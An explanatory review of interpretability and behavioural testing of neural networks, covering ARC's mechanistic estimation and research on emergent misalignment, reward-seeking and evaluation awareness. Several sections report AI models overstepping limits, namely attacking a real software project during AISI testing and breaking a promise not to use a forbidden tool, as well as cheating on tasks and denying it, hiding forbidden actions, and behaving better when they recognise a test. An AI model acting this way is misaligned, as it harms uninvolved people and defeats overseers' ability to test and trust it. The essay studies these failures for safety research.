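The total surprise is the surprise of the facts about the parameters that the explanation has to include, plus whatever surprise remains about the network's performance once someone has the explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, if training in effect picked one setting of the parameters from 2⁴⁰ equally likely ones, it supplied 40 bits of optimisation, so an explanation with a total surprise of 40 bits or less would be enough.

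ARC works through this for a network with ten parameters. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which for two numbers is the smaller. It has two hidden units, and each outputs zero whenever its total input is negative.

A person can write down a perfect network of this design. After reading both numbers, its first unit holds max(0, x₁ − x₀) and its second holds max(0, x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

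Training found an imperfect version of this solution. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first, so that Δ should be positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₁ > x₀. If we plot x₀ and x₁ on a plane, the trained network divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge,

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. In four of the wedges, the network is right as long as a particular one of the two coefficients is larger, and it is. For instance, when both numbers are positive and x₁ is the larger, having a₁ > a₀ guarantees that Δ is negative.

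The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. A perfect network would have a₀ = a₁ there. In the trained network, they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network's answer therefore changes along a slightly different line, x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀, which is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian. All the errors fall in the gap between the two lines. There is one gap in each of the two wedges, so together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC's inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The error rate is therefore

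(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900

The measured rate is roughly 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to produce an estimate this close, whereas ARC used only a few arithmetic operations.

The facts that ARC had to check about the parameters carry the following surprise:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden units is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
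| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of 2 wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The algebra adds no surprise, because it would be valid for any parameters. Almost none remains after the explanation, since the predicted error rate is essentially exact.

ARC judges, without measuring it, that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation used to select the network, because training probably had to tune the nearly equal coefficients. The size of the parameters puts an upper limit on the optimisation, but if each takes 32 bits, that limit is 320 bits, which is too loose to show whether the true figure is 40 or 20. The error rate is much easier to check than the claim of full understanding.

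### From 10 parameters to 432

ARC explained the ten-parameter network by checking its wedges one at a time. The number of such regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. For a deep network, an explanation that checked every region would contain far more surprise than the parameters could hold, and would take much longer to compute than a sample of the network's outputs.

The next network that ARC describes has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's parameters to avoid checking every case separately. The resulting estimate was roughly as good as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than in the ten-parameter case. It could also use what it had learned to hand-build a network that is 99.99% accurate.

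A network of the same kind with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Despite substantial effort, ARC does not fully understand it. ARC found approximate roles for five of its sixteen hidden units. One holds the largest of the numbers before the most recent one, or zero if all of those are negative. Another holds the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that maximum. Others hold similar quantities that leave out one earlier number.

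These "leave-one-out" maxima suggest a way to do the task, because leaving out the largest number in a list makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate, much as other researchers had hand-built a curve detector for InceptionV1.

ARC does not consider the 432-parameter network explained. Most of the other eleven units have dense connections that ARC has not worked out. It also has not matched most of the trained network's units with units in the handmade one, or determined how its approximations affect the result. Someone who used the handmade network as a model of the trained one would predict an error rate of 1%, but the true rate is 4.7%. ARC's standard is useful here because it shows that a convincing explanation leaves out most of the errors.

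Sampling is also hard to match. Running the network on 10,000 random lists typically estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this accuracy mechanistically, and says doing so for most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough. Because a single good estimate might be luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the parameters many times and averaging the estimate's squared error over the resulting networks.

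The models in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. A language model with a trillion parameters is over two billion times as large as the AlgZoo model with 432. ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely will practically have to be able to explain these networks first.

### Wide random networks

Larger networks are easier to analyse before they are trained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study fully connected networks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with random parameters. Their method uses a particular network's parameters to estimate its average output on random inputs without running it.

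The calculation for a single unit in the first layer is exact. The unit computes max(0, w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ), where the inputs X₁ to Xₙ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s² = w₁² + … + wₙ², so the unit's average output is s/√(2π). If the squares of the weights add up to 2, the average is about 0.56.

Later layers are harder because the first layer's outputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. Wu and colleagues estimate the cumulants of each layer in turn, up to some maximum order K. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. These departures stay small in a wide network because each unit sums many small contributions. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ,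 where n is the width.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a large enough width n, their best method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while ordinary sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes that the units apply polynomial functions. It also assumes that ε² is at most of order 1/n², so it covers only fairly precise estimates.

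They also tested the method on networks whose units output zero for negative inputs, as in ARC's small models. At a width of 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

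The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that it output 1 only when a value passed a high threshold. They compared their method with a sampler that used a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 runs. Such a sampler is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimates had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000.

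These results are good, but they are for random networks, which nobody relies on in practice. Random parameters have no structure from training, so the estimator does not need an explanation π, and the experiment does not test whether anyone can find explanations of trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a method of updating the estimator after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

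The method works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an estimator that ignores them will then be wrong. Wu and colleagues may have seen this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network was no longer random. ARC had earlier made progress on a simpler case, networks with one hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained, but had not solved it.

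The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues can provide one because their inputs are normally distributed. A hospital has a collection of chest scans but no formula for the distribution they come from, and extending the method to such inputs is still an open problem.

### What the estimation contest added

In late May 2026, ARC and the platform AIcrowd announced a public contest to improve on ARC's methods for random MLPs. ARC said these methods break down as the networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

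The first phase of the challenge used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. Variations on sampling tended to do best, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, concludes that methods like ARC's could not compete with sampling on networks this deep. It cites measurements in which the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory.

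For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make ARC's type of method more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. The change reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, so with K = 3 the conjectured limit on the error falls by a factor of 512. The method had already beaten sampling at L/n = 1/64, in experiments with four layers of 256 units.

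Cumulant methods scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on these networks, according to *Everything we tried*, a write-up by 504aldo, a contestant then in around tenth place. ARC's original third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed computation. 504aldo, who directed Anthropic's Claude to write all the code, found an exact shortcut that brought it within the limit. Another improvement roughly halved the error by approximating some fourth-order information from the covariances, using one number per layer.

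The contestant fitted those numbers to eight example networks and does not know why the approximation works. The estimator is mechanistic by ARC's rough test, because it runs no samples through the network it is estimating. But it assumes that a pattern found in other networks also holds in this one, and mechanistic estimates are supposed to avoid that kind of inductive reasoning. The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" is therefore a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

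The contest has made it possible to estimate deeper random networks than before, provided they are also wide. It did not cover estimating trained networks, which AIcrowd describes as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", so it did not change the limit for trained networks, which lies between 32 and 432 parameters.

Some entries from the first phase also combined the two approaches. One of the most accurate published methods used a quick calculation from the parameters to identify the units that would almost always be off or on, then used its samples for the remaining, uncertain units. The calculation gave only a partial account of the network, but it made sampling more efficient.

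### Whether complete explanations are feasible

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists usually assume something similar, which Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". The second bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50".

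He is hopeful about the second bet because mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Developers now find much more complex behaviours by gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of parameters during training. Perhaps gradient descent could find the explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

So far, the evidence from AlgZoo is against the bet. Training produces a 432-parameter network automatically, but ARC's researchers have not managed to explain one despite substantial effort. This is not decisive, because they worked mainly by hand and the bet is about automated search. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

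Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved away from complete explanations in 2025, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that is not stated in a model's output.

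Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude models have taken part in cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. These are good reasons to use partial explanations now, but they do not show that complete ones are impossible or that partial ones will be enough for more capable models.

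ARC makes the opposite complaint, that researchers who do want complete explanations have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. But it also has a practical aim, and thinks even partial success in estimating rare events could be useful.

The two sides often want to answer different questions. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular system can change a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour stops, and may never need to know what most of the network does. A developer who wants to show that a model will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses needs a more complete explanation, because a single missing connection could make the estimate wrong by a factor of a billion, as in the example of the three conditions. The contest's hybrid methods suggest that partial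 knowledge can still reduce the number of samples a tester needs, but nobody has shown that it can reduce them enough to support a one-in-a-billion claim about a large trained model.

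## Whether good test behaviour carries over to new conditions

Developers who release a large network cannot fully explain how it works and have no proven theory of its training, so they extrapolate from its behaviour in tests. Researchers have checked many such extrapolations, with mixed results.

### Fifty copies of one classifier

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for underspecification in the kind of networks that companies use in products. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. They also made thirty copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection.

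They then gave every copy several stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Most used ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
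| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies that were almost equally accurate on the held-out test differed much more in their accuracy on damaged pictures. This matters more than the overall fall in accuracy, which was to be expected. If the ResNet-50 scores on pixelated pictures are roughly normally distributed, 95% of the copies score between about 15% and 24%. A developer could not have picked out the better copies beforehand, because a copy's held-out score was only weakly related to its score on damaged pictures.

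D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a classifier trained on the photographs relied on the ink. Every network that fits such data well should have the same defect. When identically trained networks differ, more than one rule fits the data, and the random seed determines which one each network learns.

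The same thing happened with a medical model that detects eye disease from pictures of the retina. Ten copies of the model varied more in accuracy on pictures from a new type of camera than on the standard test. The new camera set was smaller (287 pictures, compared with 3,712), but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that sampling noise was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Their evidence from a skin-condition model is weaker. One of the four skin types they examined showed more variation than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but across four independent tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

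They also trained a hundred versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the versions differed in how closely their gender associations for jobs tracked the share of women in those jobs, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51.

Li and colleagues' bracket networks disagreed even more, but on strings selected to separate the two rules.

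In the ImageNet results, BiT did better than ResNet-50 on the held-out test and on every stress test. D'Amour and colleagues also cite other work in which larger models and training sets improved both kinds of score roughly together. A held-out test therefore seems to be a reasonable guide for choosing between methods of very different quality, but it is a poor guide for choosing between networks that score the same.

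A developer can look for underspecification without examining a network's internals, by training several copies and counting how often they disagree on new inputs. The inputs don't need labels. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures of object types that also appear in ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. Part of the increase reflects lower accuracy, since networks that are often wrong have more ways to differ. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because all the copies may rely on the same misleading feature. A company that spends most of its computing budget on a single training run also can't train the copies this method needs.

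### Narrow training with broad effects

The stress tests changed only the inputs, but further training changes the network itself. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to that training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of open questions about unrelated subjects, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class.

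Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other researchers surveyed before publication found the result highly surprising. They had presumably expected the training to affect little besides how the model wrote code, and a developer with the same expectation would have retested only the code. People failed to predict the change, though a few well-chosen questions were enough to detect it once somebody thought to ask them.

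Repeating the original model's safety tests might not have revealed the misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model can still refuse directly harmful requests while becoming more misaligned in open-ended conversation. It also describes later experiments that produced the effect in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using training data such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

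One of these experiments needed only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of update to a matrix of parameters. The update has the form ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers. For an activation x, it adds

ΔW x = (a · x) b

to the layer's output. Whatever the input, the adapter can only push the output along the single direction b, and the input determines how far. An adapter this simple has no room for separate rules about medicine, politics and power. The broad change must come largely from what the rest of the model already does when something pushes its activations that way.

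In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately or highly with those on unrelated test questions. The misalignment was uneven, and the original model's activations on a question could help predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether training could reach an equally good fit without the broad misalignment, and found no strong examples of this.

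These analyses partly explain why the effect spreads. But researchers carried them out after Betley and colleagues had found the effect, so the analyses do not show that anyone inspecting GPT-4o beforehand would have predicted it.

### Two aims that earn the same reward

Two models can behave identically in a test because they follow the same rule, or because they have different aims that require the same behaviour there. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied an example of the second in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeker does what it expects its grader to reward, so whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, it acts like a model that does what its developers intend.

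Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They generated a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

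Let R(G+, D−) be the rate of the behaviour in the copy that learned that the grader wants it and the developer does not, and R(G−, D+) the rate in the copy that learned the reverse. The difference R(G+, D−) − R(G−, D+) is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the developer's. The two preferences must conflict because a well-meaning model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users and developers share it.

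They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The first behaviours concerned programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over fourteen kinds of task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, the preferences changed comparatively little during training.

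In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one.

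Suppose a company had tested only the late version that expected a reward for honesty. It would have found that the model kept its promise in 91% of cases, and that figure would have been accurate for as long as the model still expected the reward.

The main weakness of the experiment is that fine-tuning on documents may change more than one belief. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Later versions might also absorb documents better, though Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. The figures are also for training versions without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

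To check the method, they trained other models to please a known authority and tested whether it could identify that authority. It usually could, but on three of four evaluations it wrongly indicated that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. It also found a larger gap in favour of the grader in models that had learned to cheat on tests. On one style choice, learning to cheat raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

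A defender of behavioural evidence can reasonably count the method as a success. Højmark and colleagues altered the models' parameters, but they drew their conclusions from the models' outputs. They did not need an account of how the models represent a grader, although they did need to suspect reward-seeking first.

### Answers and actions

Asking a model about a situation takes much less work than staging it. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were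 off.

AISI had not expected behaviour this severe. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such conduct. A configuration mistake also left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI had in effect assumed that good behaviour elsewhere would carry over to a long, frustrating task.

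Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

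After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen additions. Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out an attack. This usually stopped the model, but it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

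Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. The models also often failed to consider harm at all, and reasoned about it explicitly in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

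Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to difficult tasks with many steps. They could not test this without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Even without an explanation, the result is a strong reason not to predict a model's behaviour from its answers about what would be wrong.

Asking models about their behaviour afterwards may be no more reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

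### Tests that a model recognises

Newer models can also be harder to test because they may suspect that they are being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

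A simple calculation shows how this weakens a test record. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at a rate r whenever it does not recognise a test, the rate that testers measure is

(1 − a) r

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half its tests, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If a later model recognises 95% of its tests, they measure 0.1%. The measured rate falls tenfold, even though the later model behaves no differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

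By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound of 0.1% on a model's failure rate, at 95% confidence. If the model recognised 95% of those trials as tests, only about 150 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound for that behaviour rises to 3/150, or 2%. If it recognised all of them, the trials put no upper bound on how often it fails when it doesn't recognise a test.

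Testers rarely know *a*. A model's written reasoning gives a rough idea of its value, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can undermine even a test designed to detect that recognition. In examples that Højmark and colleagues collected, models noticed that a prompt put a grader's wishes in conflict with a user's and chose the user, in one case because they expected graders to reward that choice. Partly for this reason, the researchers taught models about the grader through fine-tuning instead of stating its preferences in the prompt.

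When a network moves to a new camera, testers can collect pictures from that camera. But no test can directly show how a model behaves when it is not being tested, although testers can make a test look more like ordinary use or study what the model does in real use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only in monitored internal use, after an initial 24-hour review. The model may have recognised that the review was a test, or internal use may have involved longer tasks that were hard to reproduce in a day.

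In AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that the setting is not real. Such a statement doesn't show that the model knew nobody could get hurt. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and gave poor reasons for doing so. In the replays, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which any human programmer who uses Claude might have. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models say they are in a simulation even in ordinary use.

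### Forecasting rare outputs

Behavioural evidence has sometimes supported predictions well beyond the original test. A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that larger scale from a test in which none occurred.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request may produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Jones and colleagues define a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A single pass or failure gives little information about a rare behaviour, but researchers can measure p even when it is tiny, often from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.

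A harmful answer that is unlikely on any one request can be likely over many. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. In practice, a few requests usually account for much of the risk, so those requests matter most to the forecast.

Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one request in n reaches. It indicates roughly how dangerous the worst of n requests will be. A branch of statistics that studies extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large enough n,

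−ln(−ln Q(n)) = α + β ln n

where α and β are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous requests in the test and extend the line to a larger n.

If one request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If the straight line continues, −ln Q falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, to 6.1 at 10,000 requests and 4.1 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have a p of about 1.7%, or about one success in sixty attempts. A developer who had run each of 1,000 requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

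Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. From 900 requests, they forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also report success with other behaviour, such as taking actions to gain power, and with forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests.

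Across all the sizes tried, 72% of the worst-request forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of these misses may be harmless, since it hardly matters whether a probability is 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁹. The method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution.

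These forecasts are useful and require no knowledge of the model's internals, but the test requests and the later requests must come from the same source. Jones and colleagues generated both by giving another model the same instructions, and they assume that attackers do not adapt. If a person reads a refusal and thinks of a cleverer request, that request comes from a different source.

The line is also an empirical pattern, not a mechanistic estimate. Hilton imagines a model that misbehaves only once it detects that the year is 2032. Its p could be zero for every request in an earlier year, so measurements on those requests would not make the line turn upwards.

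### Extrapolating from trends

Developers also use the behaviour of existing models to predict how models they have not yet trained will behave. In 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of that computing power.

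Individual abilities were less regular. On a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

One reason for such surprises is that steady improvement on the steps of a task can produce sudden improvement on the whole task. If a task has ten independent steps and a model must get every one right, raising its success rate per step from 70% to 90% raises its success rate on the task from about 3% to 35%. A plot of only the final scores might show almost no progress and then a jump. Measuring each step separately would make the jump predictable, but only if the steps are known.

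AISI's work on cyber skills shows that a trend can continue in the same direction but at a different speed. AISI found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete without help was doubling every few months. The doubling then sped up, and recent models exceeded the earlier trends. Small differences in the rate soon have large effects, since doubling every eight months gives an eightfold increase in two years, while doubling every four months gives a 64-fold increase.

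AISI found that letting models use more computation on each test task changes both their measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. A forecast based on tests with one computation limit may therefore be wrong for users who can pay for more, even if the models develop as expected.

Trends in models' behaviour seem less reliable than trends in their capabilities. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, more recent Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but AISI found in a simulated evaluation that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. A developer has much less basis for extrapolating from such results than from measurements of loss, particularly if each new model is also better at recognising tests.

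### The changes that tests have handled

Behavioural evidence has predicted well how a model handles more inputs from the same source, and has predicted its average performance fairly well as its size and training increase. It also roughly predicts how different methods rank on damaged inputs. It has been much less reliable when developers choose between networks with equal scores, train a model further, give it a long task after testing it with questions, or use it where it no longer detects signs of a grader.

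In the successful cases, testers could vary the relevant quantity before they extrapolated. Jones and colleagues saw how the worst request changed as their sample grew, and OpenAI saw how loss fell across a series of smaller models. In most of the failures, an important factor stayed the same throughout the tests. For example, all the retinal pictures came from familiar cameras, or the grader always rewarded what the developers wanted. More tests under the same conditions would not have revealed that the network's behaviour depended on that factor.

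Testers who suspect that good behaviour depends on a particular condition can often vary that condition. D'Amour and colleagues did this with cameras and Højmark and colleagues did it with beliefs about the grader, and neither group needed a mechanistic account. But test scores do not show which conditions have stayed the same, and the presence of a test is an especially hard condition to remove.

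## How treating a model as a black box affects trust

Most people who use a neural network know much less about it than its testers do. They decide what to use it for after trying a few questions, hearing about a benchmark or following a colleague's advice. Sound tests don't protect them if they use the model for something the tests didn't cover.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A model is trustworthy for a task if there is good evidence that it will do the task well. Trust is an attitude people have towards the model, and it may not match the evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust from reliance, which is behaviour such as accepting a piece of advice. Someone may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

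Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Suppose a model advises on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 80 right. A doctor who accepts all of its advice also gets 80 right, and over-relies on the model 20 times. A second doctor rejects 15 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, but also 10 of the 80 right ones. This doctor gets 85 diagnoses right but agrees with the model only 75 times, so a hospital that measured only agreement would prefer the first doctor.

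A short run of successes can create far more trust than it justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

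Ten correct suggestions are weak evidence that a system is reliable, since one that is wrong about 26% of the time has a 5% chance of producing them. The figures show that expertise in reading mammograms only partly protects radiologists from being misled, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made errors common.

### Expecting a model to fail like a person

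People who can't see how a model works often judge it as they would judge another person. Someone who can't add small numbers probably can't do calculus either, so a mistake on an easy problem is good evidence of low ability. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) use the term "human projection" for applying this reasoning to AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was not correlated with how hard people found that problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

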